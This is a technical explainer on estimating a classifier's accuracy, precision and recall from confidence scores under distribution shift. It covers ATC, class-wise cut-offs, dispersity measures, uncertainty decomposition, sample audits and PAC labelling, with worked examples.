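With class-wise calibration, the mean confidence of the items with a given label estimates its precision, as shown earlier. The scores also give an estimate of recall:

recall of class k ≈ (sum of p_k over items labelled k) / (sum of p_k over all items)

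Recall estimates for a rare class depend on whether very small scores are accurate. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, suppose the rare-class scores add up to 70 over the 100 items the model labels rare and to 60 over the 900 it labels common. The estimated precision is 70% and the estimated recall is 70 / 130, or 54%, which both match the true counts. The 60 comes from an average score of only 0.067 over the 900 items. If the average were 0.03 instead, the estimate would be 27 missed items and a recall of 72%.

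### Difference of confidences

If validation data show that a classifier is overconfident, the estimate can allow for it. The difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the validation accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean validation confidence − mean new confidence)

Suppose validation accuracy is 92%, and mean confidence is 96% on the validation data and 90% on the new data. The estimate is 92 − (96 − 90) = 86%, compared with 90% from mean confidence alone. (The consistency measure for species models also used a drop in confidence, but it did not start from a measured accuracy.)

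The corrected estimate is exact if the classifier is still overconfident by 4 points on the new data, and it is more accurate than mean confidence if the overconfidence is more than 2 points. If the classifier is well calibrated on the new data, the correction adds a 4-point error. If the classifier is calibrated on the validation data, the two estimates are the same.

### Average thresholded confidence

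Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy from the share of items with confidence above a cut-off. The user sets the cut-off so that the share of validation items above it equals the validation accuracy. The share of new items above the same cut-off is the estimated accuracy on the new data.

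If 92% of 1,000 validation labels are right, the user sorts the items by confidence and places the cut-off just below the 920th. Suppose this cut-off is 0.8. If 800 of the next 1,000 items have a confidence above 0.8, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The three methods can thus give quite different answers for the same scores:

| Method | Validation data, accuracy 92% | New data | Estimated accuracy |
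|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | mean of 96% | mean of 90% | 90% |
| Difference of confidences | mean of 96% | mean of 90% | 86% |
| ATC | 92% above the cut-off | 80% above the cut-off | 80% |

The share is comparable with accuracy only at this cut-off. If the cut-off is instead set to 0.9 because that is a round number, the share may be far above or below the accuracy.

ATC doesn't require every item above the cut-off to be right. The share above the cut-off consists of right and wrong labels above it, while accuracy consists of right labels above and below it. The two are equal when

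wrong labels above the cut-off = right labels below the cut-off

The choice of cut-off guarantees this balance on the validation data, but the estimate is correct on new data only if the balance holds there too. If 100 of the 800 new items above the cut-off are classified wrongly and 50 of the 200 below it are classified correctly, the true accuracy is (700 + 50) / 1,000, or 75%, while the estimate is 80%.

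### Why no method works for every shift

Whether the balance holds depends on what has changed, which may not be clear from the new scores. Suppose a classifier labels a letter "complaint" if it contains the word "refund". Among 1,000 validation letters, 80 of the 100 complaints and 45 of the 900 routine letters contain the word, so accuracy is 93.5%. The next month, 425 of 1,000 letters contain the word.

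One explanation is that a faulty product has led more people to complain. Half the letters are now complaints, but complaints and routine letters still read as they did before. This is called label shift. Another explanation is that more customers mention refunds for all sorts of reasons, but a letter that mentions them still has an 80 / 125, or 64%, chance of being a complaint. This is called covariate shift.

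| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Letters labelled "complaint" | 425 | 425 |
| Real complaints among them | 400 | 272 |
| Complaints labelled "routine" | 100 | 13 |
| Precision of the complaint label | 94% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 83.4% |

The classifier gives the same labels with the same confidence in both cases. Any method that uses only these scores and the old labelled data must return the same estimate for both, so that estimate must be wrong in at least one case.

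Garg and colleagues prove more generally that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data can be worked out only if assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each class for every new item. Anyone who knew those probabilities could use them to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. A user therefore has to decide which changes are plausible. No method can detect a change that leaves the letters as they were, such as a new company rule about what counts as a complaint.

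### Why tests favour different methods

Published comparisons don't agree on the best method. Garg and colleagues tested neural networks on photographs and text. Their ATC results below use entropy as the confidence measure. Kivimäki and colleagues tested seven other kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees, on simulated data with two classes. They made each estimate from only 500 items. The table gives the average error in percentage points, after recalibration on data from the original source.

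| New data | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Garg and colleagues: ImageNet, artificially damaged photographs | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Garg and colleagues: 17 categories of animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Garg and colleagues: 17 categories of animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
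| Kivimäki and colleagues: simulated, straight boundary between classes | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Kivimäki and colleagues: simulated, curved boundary between classes | 4.2 | 4.3 | 12.6 |

The simulated shifts favoured mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy because most models stayed close to calibrated. The shifts changed only the proportion of difficult items, not the chance that a given item belonged to a class, and 25,000 labelled items were available for recalibration. In the photograph tests, however, the networks became overconfident on new images, so their mean confidence was higher than their accuracy.

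ATC has a systematic error of its own when scores are calibrated. If an item's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the expected number of correct labels drops by about 0.5, but ATC counts one fewer correct label if the item has crossed the cut-off. In another simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues, with perfectly calibrated scores, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. The published settings imply that ATC would estimate the lower accuracy at about 81%.

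ATC also needs finely graded confidence scores. One of the seven models classifies each item by a vote among the few most similar training items, so its confidence can take only a few values. Without recalibration, its ATC error on the data with a straight boundary was 22 points even before any shift, because no cut-off gave a share of items above it close to the model's accuracy. Language models that state the same few confidence scores would cause the same problem.

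The error of mean confidence depended almost entirely on calibration. Across models and degrees of shift, its correlation with calibration error on the new data was 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the curved one. Measuring that calibration error requires new labels, and good calibration on old data doesn't guarantee that it will be low. On the data with a curved boundary, logistic regression, which can draw only a straight one, had a calibration error of 0.1 points before the shift and 27 points at the largest shift. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, but mean confidence reflected almost none of that fall.

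An estimate is useful for monitoring only if its error is smaller than the change it is meant to detect. On the data with a straight boundary, the accuracy of logistic regression fell by 3 points. Mean confidence had an average error of 1.1 points, so it could reveal such a fall over several batches. ATC's average error of 6.7 points was too large for that. Kivimäki and colleagues also advise monitoring the inputs, since a model can't be expected to give accurate scores for items unlike any it has seen.

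### One cut-off for each label

A single ATC cut-off can match overall accuracy and still be wrong for every class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, published in October, deal with this in a software package called MOVAL, which fits one parameter for each predicted class. For ATC, the parameter is a cut-off t_k, chosen on the validation data so that the high-confidence share of label k is as close as possible to its precision:

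t_k = the value of t that minimises | S_k(t) − precision of label k |

On new data, the share S_k(t_k) is the estimated precision of label k, and the average over labels gives the estimated accuracy:

estimated accuracy = Σ (n_k / N) · S_k(t_k)

In the 1,000-item example, precision was 70% for the rare label and 93% for the common one. MOVAL would choose one cut-off that 70 of the 100 rare labels exceed and another that 840 of the 900 common labels exceed. Ordinary ATC would use a single cut-off that 910 of the 1,000 labels exceed. Suppose that cut-off is 0.8, which 55% of the rare labels and 95% of the common ones exceed.

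If the next 1,000 items get 300 rare and 700 common labels, and each label is as reliable as before, the true accuracy is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 93.3% = 86.3%. Separate cut-offs give exactly this figure. The single cut-off gives 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 95% = 83%. It would also lead a user to think only 55% of the rare labels are right.

MOVAL can also fit a separate temperature or a separate difference of confidences for each label. Li and colleagues tested these versions on three classification tasks with 197 shifts. Two tasks used small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with a training set in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Each had 95 artificial shifts, such as blur and noise. The third task was to sort skin lesions into seven classes, and its seven shifts were image collections from other sources. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates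 in percentage points:

| Method | One parameter for all labels | One parameter per label |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, then mean confidence | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |
| Average of the four | 6.64 | 5.81 |

The benefit was much larger for measures that depend on individual classes. Across methods, the average error fell from 21.25 to 13.95 points for F1 and from 20.40 to 14.96 for recall, but only from 31.23 to 26.99 for precision.

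Artificial shifts made up 190 of the 197, so these averages are weak evidence about real changes. On the seven skin collections, ATC with ordinary confidence had an error of 8.3 points with one cut-off and 6.0 with separate ones. In a further test, a model outlined brain lesions in MRI scans. An ensemble of MOVAL's methods estimated the model's F1 with an average error of 2.1 points on artificially altered scans and 25.5 points on scans from 12 other scanners.

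### What the remaining errors mean for a user

An average error of 3.5 points is small enough that a user could reasonably rely on the estimate to notice a large fall in overall accuracy, provided that the shift resembles those in the tests. If the true accuracy is 80%, the user would have to label a random sample of about 80 items to estimate it with the same average error.

The estimates for individual classes are much less accurate. With an average recall error of 15 points, an estimate of 70% could easily mean a true recall of 55% or 85%, and some errors are larger. Li and colleagues call their precision estimate reasonably reliable only when the class is not extremely rare and its base rate is similar in the validation and new data. Otherwise they advise confirming it with a modest labelled sample.

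The hardest test used new data containing only the two classes that were rarest in training. Separate parameters reduced the error of the accuracy estimate from 27.0 to 21.7 points, so an estimate of 60% could still mean that 40% or 80% of the labels are right. Looking up the true class of ten randomly chosen items would give an average error of at most 13 points. Checking ten items with a rare label is therefore likely to give a better estimate of that label's precision than any of these methods. Recall is harder to check by hand because the missed items are scattered among the common labels.

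Rare classes also make it harder to fit the parameters. As a rule of thumb, Li and colleagues suggest having tens of validation items per class and using one shared parameter for classes with fewer. They recommend checking items by hand when the estimated performance is below what the application needs, when different confidence measures give very different estimates, or when the estimated mix of classes is very different from the mix in the validation data.

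### When accuracy falls more than confidence

All these methods rely on confidence falling when accuracy does. In tests published in August 2026, Su and colleagues found that this link can be weak for breeds and species missing from the training data. On three of the four groups of datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points and mean confidence by only 7 to 16. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4.

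The difference of confidences would not have corrected for this. Mean confidence fell by only 11.2 points for the network whose accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, so the estimated accuracy would be 79.8%.

Su and colleagues compared the effects of new subtypes and poor image quality by damaging photographs of familiar subtypes in up to 15 ways, each at five strengths. For each kind of damage, they worked out the strength that would reduce accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. At the same loss of accuracy, mean confidence fell by 17.3 points for damaged images and 9.9 points for new subtypes.

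A monitor that tracks the share of high-confidence predictions would therefore detect a dirty lens more easily than the arrival of unfamiliar breeds. Mean confidence equals the area under the curve of S(t), so the share fell by an average of 17.3 points across all cut-offs for damaged images and 9.9 points for new subtypes, though the difference could be larger or smaller at any one cut-off. The damaged images would have triggered an alarm set for a 12-point fall in mean confidence, but the new subtypes would not, although both caused the same number of extra errors.

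A likely reason is that a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed has nothing visibly wrong with it. A network trained only on broad categories learns to ignore differences between subtypes, so it represents a new subtype much like a familiar one. Standard scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs did little better than confidence. With a cut-off that flagged 5% of the familiar images, confidence flagged only 12% to 16% of the new subtypes, and 6% on iNaturalist.

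Recalibration on familiar subtypes helped only partly. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on new subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points on the largest dataset and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. Confidence also separated right from wrong predictions less well on new subtypes. Its AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets, so abstaining below a confidence cut-off would remove fewer of the errors.

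Another possible signal is whether the predicted label stays the same after a small change to the input, such as a slight rotation. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that on clean images this stability was worse than ordinary confidence at identifying errors, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation for one group of networks. It added information on noisy images, but the gain did not carry over to kinds of shift not used to develop the check. On a set of retinal scans, many wrong labels were stable, partly because the class proportions differed between the training and test data.

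### How evenly the predictions spread

Mean confidence also ignores which labels the model gives. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, argue that this is why it tends to overestimate performance after a shift. Suppose half the radar echoes in the training data came from targets and half from clutter (reflections from the surroundings). After the weather changes, the detector labels 800 of 1,000 echoes "clutter" and the other 200 "target", all with a confidence of 1. The estimated accuracy is therefore 100%. But if half the echoes still come from targets, at least 300 of the clutter labels are wrong.

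Their method finds the smallest total change that would turn the new scores into definite labels in the training proportions, a calculation known as optimal transport. In this example 300 echoes have to change label, so the estimated error rate is 30%. Zang and colleagues report that the method was more accurate than earlier ones on measured radar data. However, it depends on the class proportions staying the same. If 80% of the echoes really were clutter, the detector could label every echo correctly and still have an estimated error rate of 30%.

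Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, study a broader family of such measures. They use the term dispersity for how evenly the predictions spread over the classes, and expect a good model to have both high confidence and high dispersity. One measure that combines them is the entropy of the average scores minus the average entropy of the individual scores:

IM = H(average scores) − average of H(scores)

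Another is the nuclear norm. It treats the scores as a table P with one row for each of n items and one column for each of K classes, adds up the singular values of P, and divides by √(n · min(n, K)) so that the maximum is 1. Singular values are a standard way to measure how much the rows vary in different directions, so the sum is small if all rows are alike. The following values are for 1,000 letters and two classes:

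| Scores | Mean confidence | IM | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 "routine" and 500 "complaint", all certain | 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 990 "routine" and 10 "complaint", all certain | 1 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 "routine", all certain | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 for each class on every letter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Neither measure gives an accuracy directly, so a user first has to compute it on several datasets with known accuracy and fit a line. Deng and colleagues measured the fit of such lines with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. On photographs of 200 bird species, average R² was 0.99 for the nuclear norm, 0.77 for mean confidence and 0.76 for ATC. On ImageNet photographs with simulated fog, flash and blur, ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm, with 0.985 against 0.975.

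These test sets had roughly equal numbers of each class, and the measures give higher scores when classes are balanced. To test unequal classes, Deng and colleagues removed images so that the ratio of the rarest class to the most common ranged from 0.8 to 0.1. The combined measures became less reliable when this ratio was below 0.4, and measures of spread alone did poorly at every ratio. Mean confidence and the difference of confidences remained reliable throughout.

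The same problem appeared when they ranked different models on one set of unlabelled data. On wildlife photographs with very unequal classes, the rank correlation with the models' true performance was 0.91 for mean confidence but −0.19 for IM, so IM would have tended to favour the worse models. On images of tissue samples with two classes, the correlation was 0.19 for mean confidence and 0.77 for the nuclear norm.

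The classes in the company's post are far more imbalanced than those in any of the altered ImageNet sets, with 1 complaint for every 99 routine letters. On such post, a perfect classifier would have a nuclear norm of about 0.77, only slightly above the 0.71 of one that labels every letter routine. Deng and colleagues suggest replacing the even spread with the real class proportions where these are known or can be estimated. To do this, the company would have to find out how many complaints arrive each month, either by labelling a sample or by trusting the classifier's own scores.

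## When low confidence is a reason not to rely on a model

A manager who reads that only 25% of the "complaint" labels scored above 0.9 may decide to stop using the classifier for complaints. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. Most of the complaint labels have low confidence.
2. Labels with low confidence are often wrong.
3. A label that is often wrong is not good enough for this job.
4. The company should therefore not rely on the classifier for complaints.

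### Where the argument can fail

Whether most labels have low confidence depends on the cut-off and on how high the model's scores tend to be. Comparing the share of labels below each of several cut-offs shows how much the choice of cut-off matters, but testing whether the scores are too low requires items with known correct labels.

The weakest step in rejecting a model for low confidence is assuming that low confidence means frequent error. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, imagine a source of labels that is always right but reports more uncertainty than its rivals. A user who judged sources by their confidence would drop the best one. The rare labels in the 1,000-item example are a milder case, since 70 of the 100 are right. To learn how often a class's low-confidence labels are wrong, a user needs to check a sample of them and measure its precision.

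Frequent error doesn't by itself make a label useless either. Half of the company's complaint labels are wrong, but they still save most of the reading. What matters is the cost of each kind of error, and how well the company would do without the classifier. (Chow's rule turns such costs into a minimum confidence for each label.)

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion may be too broad. A user who ignores the rare label and treats all 1,000 items as common loses the 70 rare items that the classifier found. Having a person check the 100 items labelled "rare" would keep all 70. Neither choice recovers the 60 rare items labelled "common".

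### Five causes and how to test for them

Low confidence has several possible causes, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Test | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Classes overlap in the data | Several people label the same items | Another measurement, or a merged class |
| Too few training examples | Learning curve | More examples of the class |
| Many similar classes | Add up the scores of similar classes | Broader labels or a shortlist |
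| Scale set too low | Compare confidence with accuracy | Recalibration or a lower cut-off |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Compare new items with the training data | Human review, then retraining |

If five people read the same letter and split three to two over whether it is a complaint, a confidence of 0.6 may be appropriate. For this test, the readers should have only the information given to the classifier. If they also have the customer's history, their agreement shows that the history helps, not that the letter was clear. If they agree based on the letter alone and the classifier's confidence is still low, the problem is in the classifier or its training.

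A learning curve shows whether more examples would help. To make one, a developer trains the model on a quarter, a half and all of a class's examples, and tests each version on the same held-out items. If precision and recall are still rising at the end, more examples will probably raise them further. A flat curve suggests that the classes overlap or that the model is too simple. If the model is too simple, Rabanser and Papernot recommend using a larger one, or training the existing one to imitate a larger one. With a rare class, the developer should repeat the training and testing on several random subsets, because two sets of 20 examples can give very different results.

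When many classes are alike, the classifier splits the score among them. A photograph might score 0.35 for one species of oak and 0.3 for each of two others. The confidence is only 0.35, but the scores for oaks add up to 0.95. If the broader label "oak" proves right on checked photographs, the classifier may be good enough for any job that doesn't need the exact species.

Low confidence is most harmless when the scores simply understate the model's accuracy. If 90% of the labels with a confidence near 0.6 are right, recalibration will raise the scores but won't improve the labels, which were already good.

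Low confidence is a poor test for unfamiliar inputs, because softmax has no score for "none of these". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models with a confidence cut-off that kept 95% of the familiar images but also, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Familiar photographs containing several objects often got low confidence. Comparing a network's internal features can fail too. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs so much like cats that a distance measure separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

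It is safer to compare the inputs themselves, starting with their dates, sources and ranges of values. A more sensitive check is to train a second classifier to tell old items from new ones. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared red wines with the white wines they had trained their models on. Among wines equally far from the training data, distance separated red from white with an AUROC of 0.54, while a second classifier reached 0.95. Such a result shows that the data have changed, but not necessarily that the labels have become worse, because the change may be irrelevant to the task.

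### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) links overlapping classes to uncertainty in the data (aleatoric) and a lack of training examples to uncertainty in the model (epistemic). If software could measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately, a user would not need the tests above to know whether to collect more examples.

The usual method starts from an ensemble and splits the entropy of its average scores:

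H(average scores) = average of H(each network's scores) + remainder

The average on the right estimates uncertainty in the data. The remainder, which comes from disagreement between the networks, estimates uncertainty in the model. In an earlier example, three networks each gave "complaint" a probability of 0.7, and three others gave it 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1. With two classes, the total entropy is 0.61 for both sets of networks. For the first set, all of that entropy counts as uncertainty in the data. For the second, 0.11 counts as uncertainty in the data and 0.50 as uncertainty in the model. *JUCAL* (2026) presents a method that calibrates the two components separately.

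It is hard to test how well a method separates uncertainty caused by ambiguous data from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge, because real data rarely show the true amount of each. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared many methods on ImageNet and found none that gave separate estimates of the two in practice.

Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes by a known process, so they could calculate the true uncertainty in the data and in the model. Estimates from 17 methods had rank correlations with the true values of 0.42 to 0.86 for data uncertainty and 0.16 to 0.69 for model uncertainty. Most methods captured the spread of plausible answers but missed systematic errors in the model. The estimated model uncertainty could therefore be low even when a model was too simple for its task.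 The outcomes were quantities rather than classes, so these figures are only a rough guide for classifiers.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on images that were each labelled by many people, about fifty per image in one dataset. It treated the spread of human labels as the true uncertainty in the data. It measured uncertainty in the model as regret, the model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. On most datasets, the images with the highest regret also had the highest total error, so the data could not show whether separate estimates of the two uncertainties were useful. On two datasets where the two rankings clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its better single estimate.

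They also found that regret is a poor guide to which items to label next. On one collection of datasets, labeling the images with the highest true regret improved the model about as much as labeling images at random, or less. Choosing images by simple entropy generally worked better. So even a perfect measure of an item's regret wouldn't show how much labeling that item would improve the model.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports better results, with one estimate tracking errors and the other tracking ambiguity. However, checking the ambiguity estimate requires records of annotator disagreement, which one of its datasets lacked. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides model uncertainty into a contribution from each class, which is closer to what a user with one doubtful class needs. It also has a test worth borrowing,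 which replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels at random to add uncertainty to the data, then measures how much the estimate of model uncertainty also rises. Until such estimates are more dependable, repeated human labels and a learning curve are better evidence about the cause of low confidence.

### A case where the warning was right

*Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (Shakhovska, Chopyak and colleagues, June 2026) describes a classifier for conditions linked to blood proteins that clump in the cold. The dataset contained laboratory results for 2,686 patients in 14 diagnostic groups. The paper's preferred model, which averages a random forest and boosted trees, was right for 26.6% of 533 test patients. Its confidence averaged 0.296 when it was right and 0.262 when it was wrong.

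Together these figures give a mean confidence of 0.271, almost exactly the accuracy. The low confidence correctly indicated that the model as a whole was unreliable, but it was probably much less useful for individual patients. If the scores for correct and incorrect predictions both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.033 between the means gives an AUROC of about 0.59. With a much smaller standard deviation, the same gap could separate correct from incorrect predictions well, so the averages alone aren't enough to tell how useful confidence was for individual patients.

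The most common diagnosis, immunodeficiency-related disease, accounted for 144 of the 533 patients. Always naming it would have been right for 27.0% of them, slightly more than the model. That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because Shakhovska and colleagues ranked models by their average F1 over all diagnoses. The model scored 0.17 on that measure, and always naming the most common diagnosis would score 0.03. A forest trained without artificial rare cases was right more often, about 39% of the time in cross-validation, but its average F1 was only 0.12.

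The true diagnosis was among the model's three highest scores for 53.1% of patients, so Shakhovska and colleagues suggest using the model to produce a shortlist for a doctor. But a fixed list of the three most common diagnoses would do better, containing the right one for 329 of the 533 patients, or 62%. The model's shortlist could still be useful if it caught rare diagnoses that the fixed list leaves out. To show this, the researchers would have to report how often the shortlist includes the true diagnosis for patients in each of the 14 diagnostic groups. The average of those rates could then be compared with the fixed list's average, which would be 3/14, or 21%.

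Individual labels differ a great deal in how much they add:

| Diagnosis | Test patients | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunodeficiency-related | 144 | 27% | 34% | 33% |
| Cryovasculitis | 135 | 25% | 45% | 49% |
| Systemic vasculitis | 38 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Hepatitis C | 11 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9% |
| Control group | 9 | 1.7% | 29% | 89% |

The hepatitis C label was right for one patient in 40, hardly better than chance. The control label was also wrong most of the time, but it raised the probability from 1.7% to 29%. (With only nine people in the control group, that figure is uncertain.)

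Some of the difficulty comes from having 14 diagnoses to choose from. In the same study, a separate classifier that only had to choose between cryovasculitis and immunodeficiency-related disease was right for 73% of patients, compared with 52% for always naming the more common of the two. Accuracy was only 64% for choosing between cryovasculitis and systemic vasculitis, below the 78% that always naming cryovasculitis would have given. Missing information is another likely cause, since doctors also use symptoms, medical history and scans, and the model had none of these.

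The mean confidence already matched the accuracy, so a confidence scale set too low was not the main problem. Recalibration reduced the calibration error for the largest group from 0.140 to 0.004 but increased it for 10 of the 14 groups, mostly small ones.

Gherardini, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) present a similar case in *CACTUS as a Reliable Tool for Early Classification of Age-related Macular Degeneration*. Their model sorts people into five stages of the disease. With a confidence cut-off of 15%, it covers half of the people and has a balanced accuracy (the average recall over the stages) of 27%, compared with 20% for guessing. They call the model useful, but a gain of seven percentage points is little to base a diagnosis on. They also say that no objective level of confidence is "enough", because the answer depends on the acceptable risk and on the cost of more data or another opinion.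 Their confidence measure must be on a different scale from the largest of five scores that sum to 1, because that score is always at least 20% and a 15% cut-off would exclude no one.

A model with low confidence can still predict much better than others, as the most accurate star classifier described earlier does. A model that is inaccurate overall can also still tend to give its correct answers higher confidence. Suppose another cryopathy model were right for the same 142 patients, but 50 of them were among the 53 patients whose predictions had the highest confidence. A doctor could use the model for those 53 and ignore it for the rest.

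### How to audit a sample

Telling these cases apart takes true labels, but not for every item. An audit can use a random sample within each combination of predicted class and confidence band:

1. Divide the items by label, and divide each label's items into two or three bands, such as below and above 0.9.
2. Draw items at random from each band, with more from the bands where errors matter most.
3. Have people label them without seeing the classifier's label or confidence.
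4. Calculate precision in each band, then weight each band by its share of all the items with that label.

Suppose someone draws 50 of the 100 rare labels at random, without bands, and finds 35 right. The estimated precision is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. This interval applies to future labels of the same kind. The interval for the present 100 is narrower because half of them have already been checked.

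With bands, the same effort could cover all 25 rare labels above 0.9 and 25 of the 75 below. If 23 and 16 of them are right, the estimated precision is

0.25 × 23/25 + 0.75 × 16/25 = 0.71

Without weights the result would be 39 out of 50, or 78%, because the sample contains too many confident labels.

If a random sample of 90 of the 900 common labels contained the expected six missed rare items, the estimate would be 60 missed items in all, with an interval of about 28 to 124. If we treat the count of 70 rare items already found as exact, recall could be anywhere from 36% to 71%.

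Bands also help here. In the example, 30 of the 60 missed items are among the 90 common labels below 0.9, so checking all 90 finds five times as many as a random sample of the same size would. The other 30 are among the 810 confident labels, so that band needs checking too. If 90 checks there find three more, the estimate is 30 + 3 × 9 = 57 missed items, and the interval for recall narrows to about 40% to 64%.

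The audit also shows whether a cut-off helps. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising a cut-off never lowers accuracy if and only if no band is more accurate than all the items above it combined. The rare labels meet this condition at 0.9, with 92% right above the cut-off and 63% below. Doku recommends checking this on held-out data before use, but the result can go out of date. In tests on film ratings split by time, confidence based on the number of past ratings violated the condition as often as random abstention did. Disagreement within an ensemble violated it less often, but still did so at times. An audit should therefore use recent items.

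### Turning a sample into a guarantee

Probably approximately correct (PAC) labelling, the method of Candès and colleagues, uses such a sample to decide which labels to keep. It applies to a fixed set of n items, each with a classifier's label and an uncertainty such as 1 − confidence. The user chooses a tolerated error rate ε and a risk of failure α, both perhaps 5%. The quantity that matters is

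L(u) = (items labelled wrongly with uncertainty of at most u) / n

Experts label a random sample, which gives an upper bound on L(u) for each value of u. The method finds the lowest uncertainty at which this bound exceeds ε. Experts then label every item at or above that level, and the rest keep the classifier's labels. If the experts are right, the finished dataset has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − α.

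This holds even if the scores aren't calibrated. L(u) never decreases as u rises, so the method fails only if the bound is too low at the point where L(u) first exceeds ε, which happens with probability at most α. Poor scores increase the number of items that experts have to label.

Candès and colleagues tested PAC labelling with GPT-4o, now an old model, on three collections of news and other texts. With ε at 5%, the method saved 14% to 28% of the expert labels, and the error stayed below 5% in at least 95% of 1,000 runs. Accepting every model label with an uncertainty below 0.1 gave an error of 10.1% on one collection and 3.0% on another. On ImageNet photographs, with a different model, PAC labelling saved 60% of the expert labels.

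The guarantee covers the whole dataset, not each class. Suppose that in the 1,000-item example, the method sends every item with a confidence below 0.9 to experts. The remaining 32 errors are 3.2% of the items, well within 5%. But 30 of them are rare items labelled "common", which is 23% of the rare class.

A user can run the method separately on the items with each label, but has to divide α among the labels for all the guarantees to hold together. For the 900 common labels, an ε of 5% allows 45 errors, all of which could be rare items. An ε of 0.5% allows only four, but supporting it takes about 600 random checks with no confident errors. The user can't run the method by true class, because the true classes are what the user is trying to find out.

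The method also divides the errors by all items, including those that experts labelled. If only 200 of 1,000 items kept the classifier's labels, 50 errors would be within the limit, although a quarter of those 200 labels would be wrong. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the expected error rate among the accepted labels. Its method accepts a new label if few known mistakes had confidence as high. On hard mathematics problems with a target of 5%, the error rate was 4.7%, compared with 11.3% for another method. This limit applies to the average over repeated use, so a single batch can exceed it. Like the PAC guarantee, it is not guaranteed for each class separately.

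### What to report and what to do

For each class, a report should give the number of items behind every percentage. The table does this for the 1,000-item example, with invented numbers of training examples and 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Rare | Common |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 260 | 1,740 |
| Test items truly in the class | 130 | 870 |
| Test items given the label | 100 | 900 |
| Share at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 | 85%, 25%, 5% | 97%, 90%, 80% |
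| Precision, all labels | 70% (60–78%) | 93% (92–95%) |
| Precision at 0.9 or above | 23 of 25, 92% (75–98%) | 780 of 810, 96% (95–97%) |
| Precision below 0.9 | 47 of 75, 63% (51–73%) | 60 of 90, 67% (56–76%) |
| Recall | 70 of 130, 54% (45–62%) | 840 of 870, 97% (95–98%) |

Using a label without review is reasonable if the lower end of its precision interval is high enough for the job, the misses are tolerable, and the checked items resemble new ones. If the job requires 80% precision, the rare label falls short, since even the upper end of its interval is 78%. Predictions of the rare label with confidence above 0.9 may be precise enough, but 25 items are too few to show it.

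Human review makes sense when a label is wrong too often to act on but still right much more often than the base rate. In the example, a person could check all 100 rare labels and the 90 common labels with confidence below 0.9. Checking these 190 labels would find 100 of the 130 rare items, a recall of 77%, and remove every false alarm. If missing the other 30 is unacceptable, the user also has to check common labels with higher confidence.

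A label should be withdrawn if its precision is no better than the base rate or a simple fixed rule, as with the hepatitis C label. It should also be withdrawn if its errors would do serious harm before anyone could correct them, or if the inputs have changed and nobody can check a new sample. Items that would have received the label should go to a person instead of getting the next most likely label. The model can still be used for classes whose labels pass the audit, but some items given those labels may belong to the class whose label was withdrawn.
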